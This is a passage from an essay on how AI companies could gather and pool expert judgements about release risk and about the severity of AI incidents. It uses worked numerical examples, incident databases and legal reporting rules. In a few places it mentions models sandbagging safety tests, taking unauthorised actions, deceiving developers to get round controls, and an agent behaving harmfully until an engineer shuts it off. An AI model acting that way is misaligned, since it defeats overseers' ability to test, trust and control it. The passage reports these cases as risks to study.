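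In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This caution is reasonable, but the rule can work like a worst-case score if one doubtful adviser is enough to trigger it. Suppose each adviser has a 10% chance of remaining unconvinced that a harmless model is harmless. If their doubts are unrelated, at least one of seven advisers will remain unconvinced 52% of the time. A company may accept that many false alarms, but adding advisers will produce more of them.

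The Critical rating also did not decide whether OpenAI released Astra. The release came two days later, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, as the company describes in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The advisory group's second judgement, about the safeguards, must have mattered more at that point. (The Preparedness Framework tells staff to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, so the two days do not mean that anybody rushed them.)

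Two models with the same rating can also go to very different users. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, but released it only to a small group of vetted customers. Google kept Gemini 4 Argon from the general public at first, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Advisers therefore need to score a particular release, with its users and safeguards, because "how dangerous is this model?" is about as vague as "Tank 912 overflows".

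A scoring form with one box for each of OpenAI's three tracked capabilities could also leave out the main reason to hold a model back. For example, a model might often take unauthorised actions in internal tests. None of the three capabilities directly describes that behaviour, although OpenAI does consider misaligned models when it reviews safeguards.

### What advisers could score

A form for a release like Astra's might ask each adviser five questions before the group meets:

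1. How likely is it that the model meets the Critical definition, as written?
2. Suppose that the company releases it to the proposed users with the proposed safeguards. How likely is it that, within a year, somebody uses it in an attack that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and that would not have happened without it?
3. If that happens, how large would the harm be?
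4. Is there any other reason to delay the release?
5. Which further test would be most likely to change your answers?

Advisers can disagree widely about what "without it" means in the second question and not notice. To apply its High threshold for biological weapons, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. But when the advisory group judges safeguards, it also considers the risk from models that other companies have already released. An adviser could reasonably use either comparison.

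In an example with invented figures, capable groups with only the tools of 2021 attempt 20 attacks a year and 5% succeed, which is one successful attack. With the models already on the market, they attempt 28 and 8% succeed, or about 2.2. With the new model, they attempt 30 and 10% succeed, or three. The new model therefore adds two successful attacks a year compared with the tools of 2021, and about 0.8 compared with the models already on the market. Two advisers could agree on every number and still give very different answers, so the form has to specify which comparison to use.

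### Estimating AI risk from test results

In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Malcolm Murray and colleagues gave experts information from Cybench, a *benchmark* made up of tasks from hacking competitions, and asked them to estimate the probabilities needed in a model of a cyber attack. A benchmark like this shows which puzzles an AI model can solve, but experts still have to estimate how often a criminal using the model would succeed against a company whose staff are trying to stop him.

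SaferAI, the research organisation behind the pilot, later built nine models of cyber attacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. The human estimates came from a Delphi study, so the experts gave their first answers alone. The researchers then combined the estimates by simulation, so that the result reflects the uncertainty in each one.

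Dividing the problem this way works like the layer of protection analysis for the petrol tank, and it has the same weakness. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an expert's estimate for each is typically out by a factor of 1.6, or 0.2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If the errors are unrelated, the typical error in the product is 0.2 × √5 = 0.45, a factor of about 2.8. But an expert who overestimates AI at the first step may well do so at all five. If the errors are perfectly correlated, they add up to 1.0, a factor of ten. Having different experts estimate different steps would reduce this problem, provided they don't all share the same general view of AI.

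SaferAI also used language models to simulate experts. This is cheap, and it may help to fill in hundreds of small estimates that no human has time for. But many simulated experts are not equivalent to a large panel, because copies of one language model have learned from the same text and their errors are probably highly correlated. If the correlation is 0.9, averaging ten of their estimates reduces the typical error by only about 5%.

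These studies estimate the risk from misuse in general. They show that experts can answer such questions with numbers, which an adviser used to words like "High" and "Critical" might doubt. However, they do not show that a company's release decisions would improve if its advisers scored alone first.

### Surveys of a company's own staff

For AI self-improvement, the researchers who use the model every day may know the most. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in this category if it helps each of OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. A company could hardly judge this without asking its researchers.

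Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a *system card* is a company's report on how it tested a model) in February 2026. The model scored so well on most automated tests of AI research ability that the tests could not rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None of the 16 thought that three months of work on better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%.

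The unanimous answer is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if 17% of a large research staff thought the model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in 20. The staff also work for the company that wants to release the model, and they presumably discuss it with each other.

The productivity estimates are more informative because they show the disagreement. Removing a single answer of 700% would lower the mean from 152% to about 115%. It would be worth asking the person who gave that answer to explain it, because they may have misjudged the effect or may have found a way of working that will soon spread to everybody else.

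A company can make a survey of its researchers less accurate by following up only with those who gave one of the answers. Suppose that 20 researchers answer a yes-or-no question about whether a model has reached a threshold. If they all understood the question, eight would say yes and 12 would say no, but a quarter of each group misread it and give the opposite answer. The survey then shows nine people saying yes, including three who meant no. If the company goes back only to those nine, the three correct themselves and the count falls to six, because the two who wrongly said no are not asked again. The follow-up has moved the count from one above the true figure of eight to two below it.

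Going back to all 20 would give the right answer. If there isn't time, the company could follow up with a random selection from both groups and publish the counts from before and after.

### Seven scores and a 1% limit

Suppose a company will not release a model if the chance of a particular severe outcome within a year is more than 1%. Seven advisers independently estimate the chance at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%.

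| Pooling rule | Result | Against the 1% limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 0.3% | Release |
| Geometric mean | About 0.4% | Release |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.03% | Do not release |
| Highest score | 5% | Do not release |

Whether the company releases the model depends on the pooling rule. Under the arithmetic mean, one adviser almost decides it alone, because their 5% estimate makes up 69% of the total. If that adviser had written 4.7%, a difference too small for anyone to judge in a risk like this, the mean would have been 0.99% and the model would have passed.

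Under the median, that adviser has no more influence than anyone else, and raising their score to 50% would leave the result at 0.3%. At least four of the seven would have to put the chance above 1% to stop the release, whereas under the arithmetic mean a single worried adviser can stop it. As with the radiotherapy scores, the company should choose the rule for combining the scores before the advisers give them.

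I would not treat any of these results as an automatic decision. Two of the rules put the risk near or above the limit, and the scores differ by a factor of 50, so the most useful next step is to ask the person who wrote 5% why. If the reason is that they got past the safeguard in an afternoon, the others can try it themselves. If it is general unease about AI, the group will have to decide how much weight to give it, but the chief executive will at least know about it.

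The limit also needs a time period and a number of releases. A company that releases ten models a year, each with a 1% chance of causing the severe outcome, has a 9.6% chance of causing it at least once if the risks are unrelated. At 0.3% each, the chance is about 3%. Advisers who look at one model at a time may find every release acceptable without seeing the combined risk.

### The case for sealed scores

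A *sealed* score is an independent score that nobody opens until everyone has submitted theirs. The main argument for sealed scores is that release decisions share most of the features that made the discussions described earlier go wrong. The advisers differ in rank, the leadership may already have a launch date in mind, and each specialist knows something the rest don't.

The chief executive should also receive the sealed scores with the recommendation, so that early doubts don't get lost as they did before the *Challenger* launch.

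AI companies can check some estimates about a model within weeks, whereas nobody can check an estimate that a petrol tank will explode once in 500 years. On 7 August, for example, OpenAI's advisers could have estimated the chance that further tests would show Astra to be at the Critical level. By 1 September, the company had decided that Astra was at that level.

One way to mark such predictions is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, someone who had said 75% would get (1 − 0.75)² ≈ 0.06, and someone who had said 10% would get 0.81. One question shows very little about anyone's judgement, but 30 questions over a year or two would start to show how good it is. Somebody other than the scorers should determine the results, because the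 scorers might otherwise be marking their own work.

A company that predicts test results well could still be bad at predicting catastrophes. Nobody appears to have compared release decisions made with and without sealed scores, so the case for sealed scores rests on evidence from other kinds of panel.

### Objections

Few people are qualified to score these risks. Someone who understands viruses may know nothing about computer security, and a company can't show an unreleased model to anybody it likes. Reviews of chemical plants have the same problem, and the same remedies apply. Advisers can leave questions outside their expertise blank, and a group of three or four can score each subject. OpenAI already allows its advisory group to ask for independent expert opinions, and OpenAI could collect those before the experts hear what its own staff think. Three scores don't give a very reliable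 average, but they are enough to reveal a disagreement.

All the advisers rely on the same test results, so I think their errors will be highly correlated and averaging their scores will help less than enthusiasts might hope. OpenAI worries about *sandbagging*, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. If a model performed below its ability in the tests, all seven advisers would probably score its risk too low, even if their scores were sealed. A company could reduce the problem by giving some advisers direct access to the model as well as the report, or by having a second team design its own tests. Sealed scores can still show whether advisers interpret the same results differently.

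A pooled score could also dilute responsibility. If the average is 0.4% and the limit is 1%, the chief executive can say that the panel decided. The company should therefore treat the scores as advice and have the person who decides write down the reasons, especially for a release that several advisers scored above the limit. Under OpenAI's framework, one named person already makes the final decision, and using sealed scores would not require changing that.

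Lawyers may dislike the idea because, if an attack later kills people, a form on which an employee put the chance at 5% will be awkward in court. Advisers who know this might write lower numbers than they believe, and the scores would then be worse than having none. Leaving names off the forms would protect individuals but not the company.

Companies already have to write a good deal down. OpenAI says that it documents its justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the circumstances in which that justification might no longer hold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed 12 companies' frameworks, notes that new laws increasingly use such frameworks to hold companies to account. A regulator could reduce, but not remove, the legal risk of recording high scores by promising not to treat one high score as proof of negligence, since a panel on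 which nobody ever gives a high score is probably not doing its job.

Speed is a weaker objection to independent scoring. Astra received its Critical rating 25 days after OpenAI's first public statement about it, and filling in a form takes perhaps an hour once an adviser has read the evidence. In an emergency, however, whoever gives the instruction to stop a model should not have to wait for seven forms. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can stop the output of models in research use within 35 seconds of such an instruction. The panel can review the decision to restart.

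The last, more fundamental objection is that a probability may be the wrong thing to estimate, because many thresholds depend on what the evidence can establish. An adviser might think there is only a 2% chance that a model is at the Critical level, but also that the tests were too poor to rule it out. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the second opinion matters more. OpenAI also points out in its Frontier Governance Framework that some tests can help rule out a capability but cannot prove that a model has it.

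The form can deal with this by asking separately how likely the model is to meet the definition and whether the tests are good enough to rule that out. An adviser who answers "2%" and "no" is asking for better tests, while one who answers "60%" and "no" is asking for better safeguards as well. A group that only discusses whether it can "rule out" the Critical level might never notice that these two advisers disagree.

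### Outside evaluators and auditors

Sealing the scores doesn't correct for a motive that all the advisers share. If seven employees own shares in a company that will gain from a release, they may all lean towards a low score, and averaging their scores won't remove that bias. Including advisers from outside the company is meant to address this.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, as its first *embedded assessors*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their job as an independent evaluation of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements cover how to settle disputes, what conflicts of interest the assessors have to disclose, "cool off periods", and when they can publish. Anthropic's provisions for outside reviews of its Risk Reports have a similar purpose.

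An *auditor* has the narrower job of checking whether a company has done what it promised. OpenAI's framework, for example, calls for regular third-party audits of its security controls. An auditor could confirm that the Safety Advisory Group received a Safeguards Report before a release, without judging whether the safeguards would stop an attacker. If a company adopted sealed scores, an auditor could also check that nobody had opened or changed a form before the meeting.

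External assessors can defer to each other just as employees can. If METR's most senior assessor gives a view first and the other three organisations adjust theirs towards it, the company's four reports are not independent. The assessors may also need the company's permission to see its next model, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. A company that wants an independent score from each organisation should collect all four before the assessors discuss their views with each other or learn what the company's own advisers think.

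## Rating the severity of an AI incident

After a company releases a model, some of the harm its advisers tried to forecast may happen, and somebody then has to rate how serious it is. This is easier than forecasting in some ways, because nobody needs to estimate the event's frequency and there are facts to look up. But the facts may take months to arrive, some never do, and the harm may still be spreading when people give their first scores.

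Raters can also disagree about an event's severity when they know all the facts. The explosion at the Buncefield depot killed nobody, but it happened just after six on a Sunday morning, when the business park next door was almost empty. On a weekday afternoon it could have killed many people. One rater might reasonably score what happened, the *actual severity*, while another scores what could easily have happened, the *potential severity*.

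### What the incident databases record

The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) build each record from news articles, court filings and other public documents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. The editors do not rule on whether an allegation is true. They write "allegedly" or "reportedly" in the record's title while a lawsuit is pending, and state the finding directly once a court or regulator has made one. They keep "allegedly" if the parties settle without an admission.

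This is fair to the accused, but a severity rater must then decide whether to allow for doubt about the allegation. Suppose a lawsuit alleges that a chatbot's advice led to a death. One rater scores the death as if the allegation were true. Another thinks there is only a 30% chance that it is true, and so picks a lower level. The two raters may disagree only about what the score means.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to record uncertainty about an incident. Annotators who classify the technical causes of incidents attach a *confidence modifier* to each entry, marking it as known or only potential. A severity form could similarly have separate questions for how bad the harm is if the allegation is true and how likely the allegation is to be true.

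Some of the uncertainty will never go away. Paeth and colleagues point out that companies can lose the relevant logs, and that nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. They also discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the harm began or ended. Some children went into foster care, which a rater who looked only at the families' financial losses would have missed.

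New facts about an incident normally go into its existing record. Atherton and McGregor treat a later lawsuit, a recall or a corrected number of victims as part of the same incident if they stem from the same event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which merges records from three databases, follows the same rule. An incident's severity can therefore change while its ID number stays the same, so every severity score needs a date.

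A near harm counts as an incident too. In one of Atherton and McGregor's examples, a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. This is a near harm because something outside the system prevented an injury. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually isn't a near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The AIID's threshold for including an incident is fairly low, so a corrected court filing or brief damage to someone's reputation can qualify. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the AIID's reports and rate the harm. Its *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of incidents at 1,600, and its *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

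*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how an early version of the tool worked. The model first summarised the reports and listed the harms. It then rated the severity of those harms in a separate step, using only the list, because commentary in the original articles had contributed to wrong classifications. This resembles a hazard review that collects the evidence before anyone scores it. However, any harm missing from the list is never scored.

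Spot checks of the AI Incident Tracker suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The tracker apparently still used a scale from 0 to 10 at the time. AI Incident Tracker (2025) announced a change to a scale from 1 to 5 that June, and the project reclassified the whole dataset for consistency.

The current scale can mislead readers because it rates a type of harm "negligible" even when the reports don't mention it. Someone who sees "negligible" for psychological harm can't tell whether the victims suffered none or the journalist never asked. A separate "unknown" level would distinguish the two.

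The MIT AI Incident Tracker project says the tracker's agreement with expert consensus is comparable to the agreement between two independent experts. It describes an article on this as forthcoming, but until that appears, the claim is the project's own. The closest thing to evidence is a pilot study in the project's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and classified them alone, under the same instructions as the language models. They then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus label for every rating. The project compared the ratings of eight language models with those labels. On severity, several models agreed with the consensus at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other.

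However, the reviewers had not agreed very well. Their weighted kappa for severity was 0.31, which the project calls only "fair". That figure comes from 100 ratings, but these cover ten types of harm in ten incidents, so a few unusual incidents could have changed it a lot.

The comparison also gives the models an easier target than the reviewers had. A consensus of two people should contain less noise than either person's own ratings. If kappa behaves like a correlation and the consensus is close to the reviewers' average, a third reviewer no better than the first two would be expected to agree with it at:

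0.31 / √((1 + 0.31) / 2) = 0.38

A model that scored 0.33 would have beaten the baseline of 0.31 but done worse than another human. The pilot also tested ten types of harm, and the tracker now rates 13, having added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation.

These ratings may still be good enough to pick out which of 1,600 incidents to read first. The tracker describes its patterns and trends as indicative, which seems right. A regulator should read the reports on any single incident before relying on its score.

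### One exposed database, two ratings

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested rules for deciding which incidents need an international response. Their eight criteria form a sequence of questions, such as whether AI helped to cause the event, whether earlier incidents had the same root cause, how severe the harm is, and whether it is spreading across borders. They applied the criteria to ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", three as "discard", and two as "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering support.

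One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers got into its exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work much like passwords. Gomez and colleagues rated the realised harm at 2 to 3 out of 5, and the potential harm if somebody had exploited the flaw at 4 to 5.

Suppose a large panel rates an incident on a form with a single field labelled "severity". Sixty per cent of the raters score what happened, at 2.5 on average, and the other 40% score what could have happened, at 4.5. The panel's mean is 3.3. If the proportions were reversed, it would be 3.7. Adding raters would make the mean steadier but would not move it towards either 2.5 or 4.5. The median is no better, because it mostly depends on which question the majority answered.

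Discussion might not settle a disagreement about severity if each side thinks the other is exaggerating or complacent. The solution is to rate actual and potential severity separately and keep both ratings. A company needs the actual severity to know whom it has to help or compensate, and the potential severity to know how urgently to look for similar flaws.

The form also needs a rule for how much worse an outcome raters should consider, since almost any failure could have become a catastrophe if enough else had gone wrong. The AIID's definition of near harm suggests removing only the outside factor that prevented the harm. For Moltbook, that means imagining that criminals had found the database before the researchers did, but not that every other safeguard failed as well. Airlines have a similar method, published in 2010 by a working group called ARMS. Raters judge what the most credible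 accident would have been if the event had escalated, and how effective the remaining barriers were.

Raters can also give different scores because they differ over what counts as one incident. People used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues think a single image might score 2 or 3, and the whole pattern 4 or 5.

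The scale was a problem in the Grok case. Gomez and colleagues say that the case passed their severity test, which requires level 4, even though under the scale's quantified definitions it reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none. They evidently made a broader judgement than the definitions allow, and another team might not have.

Using only the highest category score doesn't solve this, because an incident at level 3 in four categories gets the same score as one at level 3 in a single category. MIT FutureTech tells experts to use this method on a related scale for forecasts. Adding the levels doesn't work either, because Mylius does not claim that a level of financial loss is equivalent to the same level of physical harm. It's safer to report the score for every category.

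Gomez and colleagues gave all these ratings themselves and acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some points differently. Their study shows why two careful raters could disagree about Moltbook, but does not measure how often raters disagree.

Some harms have no single event to score. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or at least 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, or more than a million, show signs of suicidal planning or intent. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate of harm and acting when it changes abnormally.

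In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show why the rate matters. American records of crashes involving autonomous vehicles rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven more than tripled, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. A panel that rated each crash separately would have missed this fall in the crash rate.

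### Agreement on other severity scales

Hospitals and software companies have rated severity for much longer, and researchers have tested how well their raters agree.

In 2007, Ryan Forrey, Craig Pedersen and Philip Schneider published a test of an American index for medication errors. The index has nine categories, from circumstances that could cause an error to an error that may have contributed to a patient's death. The researchers asked 101 users of an error-reporting system to classify 27 written scenarios. Kappa was 0.61, which is much better agreement than the MIT reviewers reached on severity. Kappa rose to 0.74 when the researchers merged the nine categories into six. Giving raters a flow chart or a computer program made no difference.

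Ratings on the index depend mostly on what happened to the patient, and everyone rated each scenario from the same short account. Raters of a real incident often lack both advantages. Still, the result suggests that people can agree reasonably well on actual severity when the facts are settled and the categories are concrete.

Potential severity seems harder to agree on. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) compared coders' independent labels for 150 incidents involving children and AI. Agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on flags for the worst case.

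A scale written for actual harm can also be hard to apply to potential harm. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used a World Health Organization scale to judge how much a wrong medical decision could hurt a patient. The definition of the scale's lowest class includes the words "no symptoms were detected", but no patient had received the treatment in question. Each clinician therefore had to adapt a definition about past events to a hypothetical patient, and two clinicians could easily do that differently.

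Software security analysts use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate a flaw's potential harm from 0 to 10. The base score reflects what an attacker could do with the flaw, whether or not anyone has used it. The analyst answers separate questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account on the target or a user to click on something, and a formula turns the answers into a score.

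Changing the answer to one scoring question can change the severity category. In version 3.1 of CVSS, a flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet to take complete control of a system, without an account or a user's help, scores 9.8, or "critical". If a user has to do something first, the score drops to 8.8, or "high".

Julia Wunder and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of these questions inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again in a follow-up survey, 68% gave different severity ratings. So at least some of the scatter comes from people disagreeing with their own earlier answers, even though CVSS breaks the judgement into parts, as Kahneman recommends. People may answer an online survey less carefully than they rate flaws at work, but these participants already knew the scale.

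### Language models as raters

A language model can rate thousands of incidents, which no panel of people could do in a reasonable time. On some tasks, models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Mengesha and colleagues had a model and several human raters judge whether incidents matched a precise question, such as one about injuries or damage caused by autonomous vehicles. The average kappa between the model and a human was 0.69, compared with 0.56 between two humans. On a question about chatbots and self-harm, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. Mengesha and colleagues call this a sanity check because they had only three or four raters per question and ran one model once. Deciding whether an incident matches a question is probably easier than deciding how severe it was.

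Agreement on severity depends on how it is measured. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model scored how harmful a chatbot's replies were in counselling conversations. When the scores were reduced to "harmful" or "not harmful", the model agreed with human annotators 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, so much of that agreement could have come from chance.

Repeated runs of a model, like SaferAI's simulated experts, probably share most of their errors, so averaging the runs' results is unlikely to help as much as adding members to a panel.

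Suppose a model judges whether each of 100 incidents reached level 4. It misreads 20 of them and gets those wrong on every run. It gets each of another ten right on 60% of runs, and it answers the other 70 correctly.

| Who answers | Expected wrong answers out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| One run of the model | 24 |
| Majority of three runs | About 23.5 |
| Majority of three people, each wrong on 24, with unrelated errors | About 14.5 |

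Three runs remove half an error, whereas three people with independent errors would remove nine or ten. Real people's errors are also partly related, so the actual gain would be smaller.

In the MIT pilot, the models' average self-consistency over three runs ranged from 69% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Opus 4.6. The more consistent a model is, the less a second run adds. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Haiku repeated its own answers least often, yet it was one of the three models that most clearly beat the severity baseline.

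Unanimous votes can also be wrong. For *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), one of the researchers checked 100 incidents on which an ensemble of language-model labels all agreed about whether somebody had relied too much on AI. The researcher, who had not seen the votes, disagreed on 22, but may have been wrong about some of those. The figures should also be read with some caution, because the paper describes half the sample as positive while its results table gives 37%.

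Combining answers from different companies' models should help more than running one model several times. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models each sort 6,639 incidents into categories. A human can check the cases where the models disagree. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so three models may provide less independent judgement than three people.

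A sensible approach might be to have the model score every incident, and have people also score all those it puts at level 4 or 5, plus a random sample of the rest to find out how many serious ones it misses. People should give their scores before they see the model's, because otherwise their scores may stay close to the model's.

### A procedure for serious incidents

For an incident that matters enough to justify a panel, the earlier method of scoring, discussing and rescoring needs a few changes:

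1. *Fix the facts together.* The group writes one dated account that separates what the sources establish, what somebody alleges and what nobody knows. It also decides where the incident begins and ends.
2. *Score alone.* Each person rates the actual severity so far and the potential severity, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. The form states the outside factor that raters should imagine away.
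3. *Discuss the gaps.* The facilitator first checks that people answered the same question, then asks which facts led them to different scores.
4. *Rescore alone.* The group keeps the scores for actual and potential severity separate, and records the reasons for any changes.
5. *Reopen the rating when the facts change.* The group decides in advance what would count, such as a new group of victims or a court's finding.

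The first step benefits from several sources. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study of aircraft that hit birds and other wildlife. Air traffic staff submitted only 7% of the reports in the American database, but they added information to another 7% that other people had submitted. For an AI incident, the developer may have the logs while a hospital knows what happened to the victim.

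The first scores for an incident like Moltbook's might look like this, with invented entries:

| Question | Five independent scores | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How severe is the harm so far? | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2 |
| How severe would it have been if criminals had found the database first? | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4 |
| How likely is the first answer to rise by at least one level within three months? | 5%, 10%, 10%, 30%, 60% | 10% |

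The answer to the third question is a forecast about harm that may still be spreading, and the company can check it after three months. The rater who wrote 60% might explain that the server keeps its logs for only a week, so nobody knows whether criminals got in earlier. The company can then look for other traces of an intruder.

When the group reopens a rating, people who remember the old score may stay too close to it. At least one or two raters should therefore be new and see only the updated facts. The group should keep the old score on file so that later readers can tell whether the incident got worse or the raters changed their minds.

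The group should also know what the rating is for. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people report less if they expect a fine. The same incentive could lower severity scores. If a level 4 rating costs the company money, its staff have a reason to write 3, even when they score alone.

Nobody appears to have tested this procedure on AI incidents. The MIT pilot came close, since its reviewers scored alone and then agreed on labels. But it had no second pair of reviewers, so it can't show whether another pair would have agreed on the same labels. Hofer's study of hospital records gives some reason to doubt that they would.

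### Urgent triage

In the first hour of an incident, five careful scores may be worse than one quick decision. Suppose that an AI agent is behaving strangely inside a company's network, and the engineer on duty can switch it off. An unnecessary shutdown costs £10,000 in lost work, while leaving a harmful agent running costs £500,000. If *p* is the chance that the agent is harmful, switching it off is cheaper whenever:

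p × £500,000 > (1 − p) × £10,000

The threshold for switching the agent off works out at about 2%. If five experts put the chance at 3%, 8%, 20%, 40% and 70%, they would disagree widely, but all of them would switch it off. Calling them together would only cause delay, so the company can tell the engineer to stop the agent when in doubt.

The case for a single cautious rater is weaker when the first response is expensive or hard to reverse. If the agent helps to run a hospital's intensive care unit, switching it off could hurt someone, so it may well be worth taking ten minutes to call two colleagues first. A cautious default also produces false alarms, and staff who have seen 20 of them may ignore the next alarm.

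Gomez and colleagues would escalate an incident immediately, without first scoring its severity, if a model had helped somebody with a biological or chemical weapon, if someone had stolen its *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model), or if the developer had lost control of it. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox.

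Whoever gives the emergency rating should mark it as provisional and set it to expire, perhaps after 24 hours. Otherwise the later panel may hesitate to change a cautious 5 given in the first hour.

### Legal triggers

The EU AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", defined as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company has to decide whether at least one of these conditions is met. It can't tell this from an average severity score of 3.4, because one death is enough even if every other kind of harm is negligible.

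California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most capable models, has its own list of "critical safety incidents". The list includes harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues imagine a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but stays below both thresholds. A panel could reasonably rate that breach as severe even though it would not meet that part of the definition.

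Most of the conditions in both laws concern actual harm. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. Gomez and colleagues find one clear exception, for a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. This behaviour counts only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, so the company has to judge potential severity.

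Independent answers can still help where a condition is vague. Gomez and colleagues note that the EU's condition of "serious harm to a person's health" gives developers no measurable threshold. A company could ask three people to write down separately whether the condition is met and which fact decides it. If they disagree, the company should check the facts they cite rather than take a majority vote. For example, if two say no and the third says yes because she has found a record of a hospital admission, the company should check that record.

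Reporting deadlines limit how long the rating can take. The EU AI Act generally gives the provider of a high-risk system at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 if someone has died and 2 for the most disruptive cases. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. SB 53 also allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company can usually fit a short round of independent answers into 15 days. When it has only 24 hours, one named person should decide whether to report, and the panel can rate the severity afterwards.
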